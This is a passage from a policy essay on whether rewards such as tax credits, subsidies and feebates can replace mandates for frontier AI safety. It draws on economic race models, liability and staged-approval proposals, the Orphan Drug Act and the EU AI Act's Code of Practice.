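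This is probably the best formal argument for trying rewards first, but it depends heavily on the model's assumption that a disaster wipes out the unsafe developer's own gains and harms nobody else. If a disaster also did outsiders harm equal to nine times the value of the prize, the lower edge of the dilemma zone would fall from 33 percent to about 3 percent, and most of the region where sanctions count as over-regulation would disappear. For a technology that might cause a catastrophe, being too lenient by mistake could do far more harm than being too strict.

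The model is also far from a real policy. It has two players at a time, who deliver the incentives themselves, in speed instead of money. This understates how well rewards could work, because a government could pay for them without slowing down any careful developer, which would solve the free-rider problem.

When real people played a similar race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), they often chose the unsafe option, even when the maximum risk of disaster was 90 percent. A disaster wipes out everything a player has earned, including the prize, according to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which repeats the game with language models. Participants' choices did not differ significantly between maximum risks of 60 and 90 percent. Those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option than those in the lead. A laboratory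 game is weak evidence about large companies, but this one suggests that a penalty strong enough to deter the leading developer might not deter one that has fallen behind.

### When speed itself is the danger

Han and colleagues treat fast, safe development as the best possible outcome. Other economists assume that speed is dangerous in itself, because it leaves less time to learn how to control the technology. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs during the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan assumes that labs racing at full speed get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. In the model, a common rule setting the best pace for the three labs together would extend the period to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe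 to 6 percent.

The labs race because each will wait only for a large gain in safety. Acting together, the three labs would accept another month of delay if it cut the total hazard by 0.25 percent. A lab deciding alone accepts the month only if the cut is 8.3 percent, 33 times as much. Of that 8.3 percent, 0.25 percentage points reflect impatience for future income, and 0.5 reflect each lab's disregard for the danger it creates for the other two. The remaining 7.5 or so come from the contest to be the commercial leader.

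Paying for safety research does not stop labs from racing. Gan tests a rule that makes every lab devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety instead of 5 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 percent, but the labs put all their remaining computing power into capability research. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4 percent. The labs also speed up if safety research becomes 25 percent more productive, so the risk falls only to 66 percent, rather than the 63 percent it would reach at an unchanged pace. In the cases where safety research improves, faster racing cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the benefit. A research credit would therefore still be worth having in this model, but most of the risk would remain.

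The government could pay labs to slow down instead. By Gan's formulas, a lab that had slowed to the jointly best pace could raise the expected value of its stake by about 2.7 percent for each month it sped up again. If the stake were worth $500 billion, the government would have to offer each of the three labs a reward worth about $13 billion per month of delay. An expected penalty of the same size would work equally well. These sums are far larger than any proposed safety credit.

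A reward that only one lab accepted would reduce the risk much less than a common rule. If one lab slows to the pace that is best for all three together, the other two cut the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a drop only 27 percent as large as the one a common rule would bring. Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026. The accord doesn't limit speed, so it leaves the labs with the same reason to race.

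These numbers describe a scenario, not a forecast. Gan set the strength of the contest so that the labs would spend half their computing power on capability research, which partly guarantees that the contest looks important. A lab acting alone demands 33 times as much safety per month as the labs would together if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, but about 7 times as much if the chance is 25 percent. The lower chance weakens the case for controlling speed but does not change the direction of the result.

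Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more hopeful about what companies can do on their own. In their model, two companies watch each other and can change speed at any time. Danger arises when the more advanced company gets ahead of a safety threshold, which rises steadily as safety knowledge improves. A disaster would end both companies' profits. The companies race if the danger is small, but if it is large enough, they keep to a safe pace without government intervention because neither wants to lose its business.

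In between, racing and holding back can each sustain themselves, because a company races if it expects its rival to race and holds back if it expects its rival to hold back. Fudenberg and Koh do not model rewards or penalties, but a modest incentive could plausibly achieve the most here. It would only need to change what the companies expect of each other, which should be much cheaper than offering them more than the prize is worth.

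Fudenberg and Koh also find that faster progress on safety makes restraint possible in more cases, which supports paying for safety research. Gan, however, found that better safety research encourages labs to speed up. The difference probably arises because Gan's labs choose a pace once and keep to it, while Fudenberg and Koh's companies can punish a rival that breaks away. Real companies can respond only to what they can see of each other's work. When companies can hide their newest systems, restraint becomes harder to sustain, because one of them can build up a lead before the other notices. A government that rewarded or required disclosure of internal capabilities could therefore slow a race without capping the pace of development.

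### What subsidies do to a race

A lab that claims a safety credit for research it would have done anyway has more money to spend. How it spends that money depends on how crowded the race is, according to *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026). In the paper's model, companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, divide limited resources between speed and safety.

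Giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner. Above a critical number of companies, it also raises the risk of catastrophe, given that AGI arrives. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the economists work, explains that extra resources may make development safer when there are fewer competitors, because companies can then increase both safety and speed.

The same tax credit could therefore reduce risk in an industry with two or three serious competitors and increase it in a more crowded one. Even in the favorable case, AGI would arrive earlier, leaving governments less time to prepare. A generous credit could also attract enough new frontier developers to push the industry past the critical number. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. That might be a good policy, but it would not be incentives-only if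 the limit came from a mandatory license.

The critical number is also the point above which the companies themselves expect to lose from achieving AGI. They race anyway because a company that drops out gives up its chance of winning and still suffers if a rival causes a catastrophe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which uses a separate model, finds a similar "suicide region" in which competition pushes companies to invest and deploy as fast as they can at an expected loss. Such companies might welcome a rule that binds them all, since slowing down alone would not restrain their rivals. Bueno de Mesquita suggests this could be one reason AI companies call for regulation while investing billions in development.

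Jensen shows what else the effect of extra resources might depend on. In that model, developers use computing power both to improve performance and to make their systems safe, but higher performance makes safety harder to achieve. If a developer doubles its spending on both, the odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of

2^(α − θβ)

where α measures how quickly safety improves with computing power, β measures the same for performance, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. Suppose α and β are both 0.5. If θ is 0.5, doubling both kinds of spending improves the odds by 19 percent. If θ is 1.5, it worsens them by 16 percent. Cheaper computing power for all developers makes the race safer in the first case and more dangerous in the second. Nobody can be confident which case applies, because there is much less research on how safety improves with computing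 power than on how performance does.

A government could instead support a single developer. In Jensen's model, a large enough subsidy can make disaster as unlikely as the government likes, because the developer's rivals become practically unable to compete and it no longer has to choose between winning and being careful. A small subsidy can make disaster more likely, because the rivals stay in the race and cut corners on safety to keep up. The result for large subsidies assumes a fixed prize for winning. It would not strictly hold if the developer also wanted to build more powerful systems sooner for their own sake, which seems true of most frontier developers.

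Choosing which developer to support is also difficult. In many of the cases Jensen examined, the government did better by supporting the developer that feared a disaster less. A reckless developer becomes more careful once it has a comfortable lead, while a careful one compromises little on safety even when it falls behind. Rewarding the safest company therefore does not always make the race safer. As public policy, though, supporting the less careful developer would give companies a perverse incentive to appear reckless in order to qualify for money. Jensen found these results by solving many numerical examples and did not prove them for every case.

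### Fines, audits and subsidies in an ordinary market

Competition can encourage companies to invest in safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) studies everyday faults such as toxic language and bad advice, not catastrophic risk. In Tsoy's model, one company supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers' questions. An agency loses money when its chatbot gives bad advice, so it has a reason to train the chatbot to be safer. Competition between the agencies generally makes them spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's profits.

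The supplier may spend too little on safety because it negotiates a separate fee with each agency and recovers only part of the value its safety work provides to all of them. The agencies might all be willing to pay for a safer model if they could agree to do so together, but separate negotiations give them no way to reach that agreement.

Tsoy compares several remedies. Minimum standards for the agencies' chatbots, audits of the supplier's model and fines for accidents can all increase spending on safety. But they reduce profits, and if they are too strict, agencies may stop using the technology or the supplier may leave the market. A subsidy increases both safety spending and profits, but it requires public money. Subsidizing the agencies increases the total spent on safety if they already do some safety training of their own, but if they rely entirely on the supplier, the subsidy has to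 go to the supplier. The government could recover part of the supplier's subsidy by taxing the companies in the market, in effect collecting the payment that the agencies could not organize themselves.

The comparison somewhat favors standards and audits because it assumes perfect enforcement. Even so, rewards do reasonably well against everyday faults. The conclusions do not apply to catastrophes, because the businesses in the model are careful only about accidents that cost them money.

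### Why a tax on harm can fail

The usual economic remedy for an externality is to make the company pay for the damage. In the opening example, a developer liable for the full $5 billion of damage would pay for the $10 million tests. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) shows that this remedy works if the developer and society agree about the risk, but fails if the developer is more optimistic. A developer that puts the chance of an accident at 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent expects to pay only $5 million in damages, so it skips the tests even though it is liable for everything.

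Such disagreement is common in AI. Guerreiro and colleagues note that Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak openly about the dangers of AI, while fellow Turing Award winners Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton consider these fears overblown. Limited liability is another problem. If the developer in the example has only $500 million to lose, a 1 percent chance of an accident costs it at most $5 million in expectation, even if it judges the risk correctly.

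A regulator could avoid some of this by charging in advance for the harm it expects. Such a tax can produce the right decision about a full release, because the regulator can charge nothing for a beneficial product and take all the revenue from a harmful one. It works less well for trial releases, in which a developer gives its product to a limited number of people to learn how dangerous it is. Optimistic developers choose trials that are too large. To correct this, the regulator would have to tailor the tax to each developer's private beliefs, but developers would pretend to be more worried than they are to pay less.

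Guerreiro and colleagues propose staged approval instead. The regulator first decides whether the product is safe enough to release immediately or needs a trial, and caps the number of users in any trial. After the trial, it either allows a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the product. This produces the best outcome in their model, even with limited liability, because the regulator does not need to know what the developer believes. British financial regulators have let companies test new products on limited groups of customers in a similar way since 2015.

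*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* is more favorable to liability. It argues that well-designed liability can discourage a company from deploying an uncertified system, even when the worst outcome is human extinction and nobody would be left to sue. The same fault might instead cause a smaller disaster, for which the company would have to pay, and a company that does not know the odds cannot safely ignore that possibility. This argument is persuasive for developers that are unsure about the risk, but less so for those that are confident there is hardly any, which are the ones Guerreiro and colleagues worry about.

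Staged approval also has weaknesses. The model assumes that harm grows with the number of users, so a small trial does little damage. That is reasonable for misinformation, but if an AI system can help design a biological weapon, a single trial user might be enough to cause serious harm. Approval before release would not prevent an accident during training, either. The model includes only one developer, so it cannot show whether a foreign rival would overtake a developer that had to wait for approval.

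Guerreiro and colleagues add in a footnote that a reward could have the same effect at the trial stage. The government would pay a subsidy to any developer that chose the right size of trial. The subsidy would have to be large enough to persuade even the most optimistic developer, which expects to gain the most from a larger trial. Since the government cannot tell which developer that is, it would have to offer all of them the same amount.

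## What would adequate rewards cost the public?

Offering every developer the same reward can be expensive. Suppose safe practice would cost five developers $5 million each and a sixth $50 million, and the government cannot tell them apart. To persuade them all, it has to offer each of the six $50 million, so it pays $300 million for precautions that cost $75 million. A fine of slightly more than $50 million would also persuade all six if they were sure to face it for not complying. If they all complied, none would pay the fine, and the government would spend money only on checking, which a reward scheme also needs.

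### Why a threat can be used twice

A government doesn't have to carry out a threat that works, so it can reuse the threat on the next company, but it needs new money for every reward that works. *Carrots, Sticks and the Multiplication Effect* (Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest, 2005) illustrates this with a dictator who rules six billion people with a single bullet, because each person would rather obey than be the one who is shot.

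A regulator can do something similar. In the earlier race example, testing cost each developer $20 million. Persuading six developers with rewards would cost the government at least $120 million, and as much again for the next generation of models. Suppose instead that the regulator has no rewards to offer and can afford to prosecute only one company, for a penalty of $25 million. It announces that it will inspect the six in a fixed order and prosecute the first one that skipped the tests. The first developer spends $20 million to avoid losing $25 million. Because the first developer complied, the regulator can still prosecute the second, which therefore makes the same choice, and so on down the list.

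This works only if the companies act separately. If all six skipped the tests and agreed to share the one penalty, each would pay about $4 million to avoid a cost of $20 million. Six companies can make such an agreement far more easily than six billion people can, so a prudent regulator would want to be able to prosecute all of them. It would still need to go to court only if they broke the rule.

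The multiplication effect also makes threats easier to abuse. In another of the paper's examples, a criminal threatens to destroy a $100 painting unless the owner pays $90. The owner pays, and the criminal comes back the next day with the same threat. A government has more reason to avoid asking for pointless precautions when it must pay for each one than when it can simply require them.

In *The Tragedy of the Carrots* (2012), Galle compares rewards and penalties more broadly and finds that penalties are usually better. Penalties bring in money that the government would otherwise raise through costly taxes, while rewards spend it. Politicians often prefer rewards anyway, because a penalty takes money from a small group that will fight it and spreads the benefit across the whole public. Arbel treats this political appeal as a reason to use rewards, but Galle compares giving in to demands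 for them to paying blackmail, because it encourages companies to behave worse in order to be paid to stop. For example, an AI lab that expected a safety credit next year might put off safety work until then.

### When a reward is the better tool

De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci's later article, *The Rise of Carrots and the Decline of Sticks* (2013), argues that penalties are better when the government knows what to ask for and everyone can provide it at a similar cost. Rewards can be better when the government does not know what to expect from whom. Suppose that 100 people in a province of a million have information about a criminal organization, and that coming forward would cost each of them $1 million, including protection. If the government fined everyone who failed to inform, nearly everyone it fined would have nothing to tell. A reward of $1 million each would go only to people with information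 and would cost $100 million in total.

In much AI safety research, nobody knows in advance who will succeed. For example, any of several labs or universities might find a reliable way to detect deception in a model, and it would be absurd to fine all those that fail. A duty to test for known dangers does not have this problem.

De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci also favor rewards when the government needs much more from some people than from others. If the cheapest way to keep a beach clean is for one person to work on it full-time, the other visitors should pay that person. A government that wanted one lab to give its best safety method to its competitors would likewise be asking much more of that lab than of the others. The argument for rewards is weaker when a company takes precautions against a danger it creates itself.

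*Carrots vs. Sticks* (Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest, 2017) adds two rules of thumb. First, if a reward and a penalty cost the same to administer, the reward is cheaper only when fewer than half of the people concerned will comply. This counts against rewards where safety depends on every frontier developer complying. Second, governments should reward activities that benefit outsiders and penalize those that harm them, because rewards attract companies into an activity and penalties drive them out. By that rule, a government should pay for safety research and penalize dangerous releases.

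### The price of an extra dollar of safety research

A tax credit pays a share of the cost of all qualifying research, including work the developer would have done anyway. How much new research it leads to depends on elasticity, the percentage by which the developer's research spending rises when the cost of research falls by 1 percent.

Take a developer that would spend $100 million on safety research without a credit. A credit at rate t lowers the cost of research by t, so with responsiveness e, spending rises to $100 million × (1 + et). The government pays t on the whole amount but gets only $100 million × et of new research. Each extra dollar of research therefore costs the public

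t(1 + et) / et = (1 + et) / e

dollars. With a 20 percent credit and a responsiveness of 1, the developer spends $120 million and the government pays $24 million, or $1.20 for each extra dollar. If responsiveness is only 0.5, the developer spends $110 million and the government pays $22 million, or $2.20 for each extra dollar. Of that $22 million, $20 million goes to research the developer had already planned.

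Rao and Simcoe's *Tax Incentives for Research & Development* collects estimates of responsiveness for ordinary research credits. The last column below applies the formula to some of these estimates, assuming a 20 percent credit.

| Companies studied | Responsiveness | Public cost of an extra dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Large companies in 14 countries, 2000–2021 | 0.5 | $2.20 |
| Two surveys of the research literature | about 1.0 | $1.20 |
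| Small companies in the same 14 countries | 1.4 | $0.91 |
| US companies, 1981–1991 | 2.0 | $0.70 |
| Small British companies | 4.1 | $0.44 |

Small companies respond more, partly because they have trouble raising money elsewhere. *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) cites recent estimates between 2 and 4, which are more hopeful than the first two rows. But frontier developers are large companies with ready access to investors, so the first two rows are probably the better guide. Some results are worse than any in the table. The review *The effects on clinical trial activity of direct funding and taxation policy* cites an evaluation of Australia's 1985 research incentive, which found that $10 million of public money induced only $1.67 million of extra investment, or about $6 of public money for each extra dollar.

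Rao and Simcoe point out that a subsidy can be worthwhile even if it costs more than the research it produces, as long as the research benefits enough other people. The tests in the opening example cost $10 million and prevented $50 million of expected damage. If a credit cost the public $2.20 for each extra dollar of testing, the public would pay $22 million for those tests, which is still less than the damage prevented.

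An industry-wide credit would be cheap but would achieve little. Suppose that frontier developers spend $50 billion a year on capability and $2.5 billion on safety. That 20 to 1 ratio of capability to safety spending is at the generous end of the range that Eyal-Cohen and Arbel give. A 20 percent credit with a responsiveness of 0.5 would cost $550 million a year and add $250 million of safety research, which would lower the ratio to about 18 to 1. By comparison, the general research credit will cost the Treasury $188.9 billion over fiscal years 2025 to 2029, or about $38 billion a year, according to figures that the Congressional Research Service cites.

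Doubling safety research would take far more than a 20 percent credit. The simple formula does not work for so large a change, but if responsiveness stayed at 0.5 throughout, the credit would have to be 75 percent. That credit would cost $3.75 billion a year, about a tenth of the cost of the general credit. Congress could afford that, but the estimate extrapolates from studies of much smaller credits.

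### How the price rises

One way to save money is to pay only for research above a baseline, such as the company's past spending. The general research credit is designed to do this, but the Congressional Research Service concludes that it targets new research no better than a flat credit would. Under the most popular version, a company receives 14 percent of its research spending above half of its average for the previous three years. Each extra dollar spent today raises the baseline for the next three years, which reduces the effective rate to about 8 percent.

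A backward-looking baseline works especially badly in a fast-growing industry. Suppose a lab's safety budget has doubled every year along with the rest of its spending, from $10 million to $20 million, $40 million and now $80 million. Half its average for the previous three years is less than $12 million, so the lab could claim the credit on more than $68 million without changing its plans. A stricter baseline would save public money, but it might exclude a lab that had always taken safety seriously while rewarding one that had neglected it until the credit existed.

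Relabeling other spending as research would add to the public cost. In China, about a quarter of the research spending that companies reported to qualify for a large tax break was relabeled. If the same share of AI labs' reported safety research were relabeled, the cost of each extra dollar of real safety research would rise by a third, from $1.20 to $1.60 or from $2.20 to $2.93. Rao and Simcoe consider the Chinese figure a likely upper limit for countries with weaker tax incentives and better auditing, but safety research may be unusually hard to audit.

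Extra spending may also buy less research than it seems to. Wages made up 70 percent of the spending that qualified for the general credit in 2014, and if experts are scarce, a credit may mostly raise their pay. The Schaeffer Center's *How Does Corporate Tax Policy Influence Innovation?* finds that research tax breaks increase spending but have much more limited effects on the resulting innovations. If half of the extra money went to raises for existing researchers, the extra research would cost twice as much. This could easily happen in AI safety, at least until more people train for the work.

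Finally, a lab may have no tax bill for the credit to reduce. Companies can deduct research and most equipment from their income immediately, so a lab that puts all its revenue into new models can have large sales and owe no tax. It can carry unused research credits forward for up to 20 years, but the delay reduces their value. At an interest rate of 10 percent, a $10 million credit that goes unused for five years is worth only $6.2 million today. Start-ups can set the credit against payroll taxes instead, but only if they have no more than $5 million in annual receipts. Haykel suggests cash payments, which would solve the problem but would mean the government was paying companies that pay no income tax.

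### Does a credit only need to shift the next dollar?

Advocates can reply that a credit only has to change how a lab spends its next dollar, not close the whole gap between safety and capability spending. Suppose a safety project costs $10 million and would bring the lab $8 million in benefits, such as fewer failures and happier customers. A 25 percent credit reduces the lab's cost to $7.5 million, so the project goes ahead and the public gets $10 million of research for $2.5 million.

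The reply is correct about projects that are already nearly worthwhile. But a 25 percent credit would not make a $10 million project worthwhile if it returned less than $7.5 million, and the lab would also claim the credit for every project it already considered profitable. Responsiveness depends on how many projects fall into each of these groups, and it is low when few are close to breaking even without the credit.

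Nobody has yet measured how strongly AI safety research responds to a credit. It could respond more strongly than ordinary research because safety teams are small compared with the labs that employ them, so moving a few dozen engineers might increase their work by a large percentage. The Congressional Research Service estimates that the best credit for ordinary research would be 14 percent if research is worth twice as much to society as to the company, and 21 percent if it is worth four times as much. These estimates give some support for the size of the proposals, since a 25 percent credit is higher than both.

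### What the Orphan Drug Act bought

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel cite the Orphan Drug Act of 1983 as a precedent for a safety credit. Drug companies had neglected rare diseases because too few patients would buy the treatments. The act gave companies a tax credit for half the cost of clinical trials for drugs that treat conditions affecting fewer than 200,000 Americans. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported in 2017 that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved 451 such drugs by the end of 2016. BioSpace's *IRA Leaves Orphan Drugs Stranded Even as Regulators Promise Progress* cites a 2024 count of more than 650.

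The credit is only part of the reason for this. According to *Special FDA designations for drug development*, the act also provides research grants, an exemption from an application fee of more than $3 million, and seven years of protection from competition. An advocacy brief, Center Forward's *Orphan Drugs* (2018), cites a 2015 Ernst & Young forecast that abolishing the credit would lead to 57 fewer new orphan drugs over ten years, a 33 percent reduction. Even on this forecast, which the credit's defenders use, companies would still develop about two thirds of the drugs without it.

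The credit was also expensive. In 2017, the Treasury expected it to cost $75 billion over the next ten years, while Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation estimated that abolishing it would save $54 billion. Divided among 57 additional drugs, that is between $0.9 billion and $1.3 billion per drug. The calculation is rough because the forecasts cover different years. Such a price might still be reasonable for a drug that treats a fatal disease.

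Some of the drugs that benefited from the credit earned high revenues. One in five of the highest-revenue drugs of 2022 were approved only for rare conditions, according to *US Spending on High-Revenue Rare Disease Drugs in 2022* (2025). A company cannot know in advance which drug will become a bestseller, so this does not prove that the credit was unnecessary. But it shows how much public money can go to products that turn out to be very profitable.

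Congress halved the credit to 25 percent starting in 2018, a change that RAPS reported would save an estimated $32.5 billion over ten years. Approvals did not obviously collapse afterward. The two counts above imply about 200 more in roughly seven years after 2016, compared with 451 in the first 33 years, although the counts may not be strictly comparable. Many of those drugs were in development before the cut, so the number of drugs in development should react sooner than approvals. *The Association Between the Orphan Drug Tax Credit Reduction and the Orphan Drug Pipeline* (Yang, 2022) compared how this number changed for orphan drugs and for a comparison group, and reported a negative association with the cut, though with a qualification. This master's thesis, written only four years after the change, is tentative evidence that the credit had some effect, but it does not settle how much.

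Unlike the AI proposals, the orphan credit works alongside a mandate. It covers, according to OMB's *Tax credit for orphan drug research*, "clinical testing required by the Food and Drug Administration", so a company that turns down the credit still has to test its drug before selling it. Congress was paying companies to develop drugs for neglected patients, and it left the safety of those drugs to the mandate. The act is therefore good evidence that rewards can steer research toward a neglected subject, but it doesn't show much about whether they could replace a duty to test.

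### Paying for restraint

A reward for restraint, such as not releasing a powerful new model, has to replace the income the developer gives up, whereas a research credit covers only part of the cost of work the developer does. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026, or about $8 billion a month.

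This figure gives only a sense of scale, not an estimate of what a month's delay would cost the companies. Their loss could be smaller, because a company that holds back a new model still sells its old ones and much of its revenue goes on expenses. It could also be larger, because a delay could lose a company customers for years. The general research credit costs the Treasury about $3 billion a month for all industries together, and replacing even half of the two companies' revenue would cost more than that. The figure that follows from Gan's model is larger still, at $13 billion a month for each lab if a lab's stake is worth $500 billion.

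The government would also have to pay again for the next model, and work out what each developer would have done without the money. Only the developer knows when it intended to release a model. It could announce a March release date, accept payment for a three-month delay, and release the model in June as it had always planned. A developer therefore benefits from inflating this baseline, whereas with a research credit it benefits from a low one.

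De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci identify another way that paying people not to cause harm wastes money. A reward for not hacking computers would go mostly to people who do not know how to hack. A reward for not building a dangerous model would attract claims from companies that could never have built one, and the government would have to judge which claimants could have.

A mandatory delay would avoid these payments, but developers would lose income and customers would wait longer for useful products. The government might still compensate developers if it wanted a single short pause and thought compensation would get it sooner. But paying developers to slow down looks unaffordable as a permanent way to control the pace of AI.

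### Making less safe developers pay

A feebate, which combines a fee and a rebate, would keep the reward without charging taxpayers for it. The government charges developers that fall below a safety standard and gives the money to those that meet it. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest discuss this kind of reward, which rule-breakers pay for.

Suppose there are six developers, and each unsafe one must pay $5 million to each safe one:

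| Number of safe developers | Each safe developer receives | Each unsafe developer pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $25 million | $5 million |
| 3 | $15 million | $15 million |
| 5 | $5 million | $25 million |
| 6 | nothing | – |

A developer is $25 million better off being safe than unsafe, whatever the other five do, so it will pay $20 million for testing. Charges and rebates always balance, so the Treasury has to fund only the inspections. As more developers become safe, the rebate shrinks and the charge grows. Once all six are safe, the feebate moves no money, and only the threat of a $25 million charge keeps a developer from becoming unsafe again.

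A feebate is also no longer an incentives-only policy, because a developer can refuse the rebate but not the charge. Like Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's plan to take back tax benefits, it requires officials to judge which developers are unsafe, and their judgment has to withstand a challenge from a company that stands to lose money. A feebate also loses some of the political advantage of rewards, since companies that expect to pay have good reason to lobby against it.

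## What happens when the most dangerous developers decline?

If a government won't pay what the most reluctant developer demands, some developers will stay out, and those may be the most dangerous ones. Voluntary schemes tend to attract the participants who least need to change, a problem economists call adverse selection.

Suppose that working safely would cost five developers $1 million, $2 million, $4 million, $8 million and $20 million, and that their precautions would remove 1, 2, 4, 8 and 20 units of harm respectively. Preventing a unit of harm could be worth far more than $1 million to the public. The government cannot tell the developers apart, so it offers them all the same reward, and each accepts if the reward covers its cost.

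| Reward offered to each | Developers that accept | Public cost | Harm removed, out of 35 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 2 | $4 million | 3 |
| $5 million | 3 | $15 million | 7 |
| $8 million | 4 | $32 million | 15 |
| $20 million | 5 | $100 million | 35 |

At a reward of $5 million per developer, most of the developers join, but the scheme removes only a fifth of the harm. Raising the reward from $8 million to $20 million persuades the last developer to join and more than doubles the harm removed, at an extra cost of $68 million. Of that, $48 million goes to the four developers that had already accepted. A developer that already worked safely would sign up first, because it would have nothing to change, and paying it would remove no harm.

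### Do the most dangerous developers have the highest costs?

The example is bleak because costs and harms rise together. The next table keeps the five costs and the total of 35 units of harm but spreads the harm differently.

| Cost of working safely | $1m | $2m | $4m | $8m | $20m | Harm removed by a $5m reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rises with cost | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 20 | 7 |
| Harm is the same everywhere | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 21 |
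| Harm falls as cost rises | 20 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 32 |

If the most dangerous developers also needed the smallest incentives to join, a small voluntary scheme would remove nine tenths of the harm, and a mandate could add little.

The row that best describes AI depends on what the government wants developers to do. If it wants them to test for dangerous capabilities, costs and harms may not rise together. The largest labs have the most capable models, but they already employ people who can test them, and the tests are cheap compared with their revenue. A modest reward might attract these labs, though much of the money would pay for tests they already run. A new company with a weaker model might have to build a testing team from nothing.

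The cost to a developer of holding back a model very probably rises with the harm the model could do. A more capable model usually earns more and can do more damage, so the developer with the most dangerous model gives up the most income by waiting. Developers that have neglected safety fit the same pattern, since they have the most work to do and the public gains most when they do it. Adverse selection is therefore likely to be a much bigger problem for a scheme that rewards restraint than for one that rewards testing.

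### Who would refuse, and could a law reach them?

Some developers would turn down any reward a government could plausibly offer. Their refusal supports a mandate only if the government could enforce it against them.

Company leaders who believe that whoever builds the first superhuman system will dominate the industry for good may value their lead above any payment. A fine may not deter them either, since it is also only money. The European Union's AI Act caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. For a company with annual sales of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion. That is far less than the $13 billion price of a month's delay derived earlier from Gan's model, so the company might treat the fine as a business expense.

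A power to keep a product off the market is harder to ignore. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains that, in serious cases, the Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The penalty for ignoring such a request is again a fine, but few large companies would want to keep selling a product that the regulator had asked them to withdraw. A model that stays in the laboratory is harder to regulate. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* page notes that the Act does not cover research, development and prototyping before release. A mandate therefore constrains a determined front-runner better than a reward does, but mainly once the company has a product to sell.

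Publishers of open-weight models release a model's weights, the numbers that result from training, so that anyone can download and run it. A publisher might accept money to test a model first. But if the tests found serious dangers, the government would want the publisher to withhold the model, and a company whose whole strategy is open release would be giving up a lot. A legal duty to test models and withhold dangerous ones would apply to publishers within the government's jurisdiction. It would have to take effect before release, because a recall can remove the official copy but not the ones people have already downloaded.

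Lawmakers may also impose fewer duties on open models. Under guidelines from the European Commission, providers of free and open-source models that meet certain transparency conditions may be exempt from some of the AI Act's duties. The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most advanced models. This limit is sensible because it preserves most of the benefits of openness, which come from ordinary models, while keeping the full duties for the very capable models that create most of its dangers.

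A foreign company may pay no tax to the government offering the credit, but a mandate can still reach it through its sales. The AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2 Scope*). A company that sells nothing in the EU and keeps no staff or assets there can ignore the law.

Government-run AI programs have little use for tax credits, and laws often exempt them. The EU's AI Act, for example, excludes systems designed exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. Governments may even push developers toward fewer restrictions. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that a US national security memorandum of June 2026 orders an end to contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products.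 A legislature could bind its own country's programs, but it has no authority over another country's. Unless governments reach an agreement, a mandate is no more effective than a reward at influencing foreign programs.

Criminal groups will not apply for safety certificates, and they will ignore licensing rules too. The law can still reach them indirectly, through the companies whose models they might steal. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that in August 2026 the Commission asked leading developers how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models. Governments could also pay labs to improve their security, and many would accept, since theft hurts them too. But if nine labs out of ten accepted, a thief could still target the tenth. Requiring every lab to improve its security would close more of that gap. For the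 same reason, the US administration wanted all federally funded institutions to buy DNA from suppliers that screen their customers.

### Europe's Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is close to a real test of which companies accept an offer and which decline. The code is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs, and signing gives companies an easier way to show that they meet those duties.

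Thirteen independent experts drafted the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice over about a year, with more than 1,400 participants from industry, universities, civil society and governments, according to a European Commission question-and-answer page. The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters concern all providers of general-purpose models, while its safety and security chapter concerns only the few whose models pose systemic risk. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic calculations.

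Signing the Code mostly saves companies trouble. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they follow the Code. Companies that don't sign have to prove compliance in some other way, such as a gap analysis that compares their own measures with the Code's. They may also get more requests for information and for access to their models, because regulators will know less about how they work.

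Signing had two other benefits. The Commission promised that for the first year it would treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment. If it fines a signatory, it must also take the company's commitments under the Code into account when setting the amount. CSET calls the resulting "presumption of conformity" a strong incentive to sign. Signing also carries little risk, since a company can withdraw at any time.

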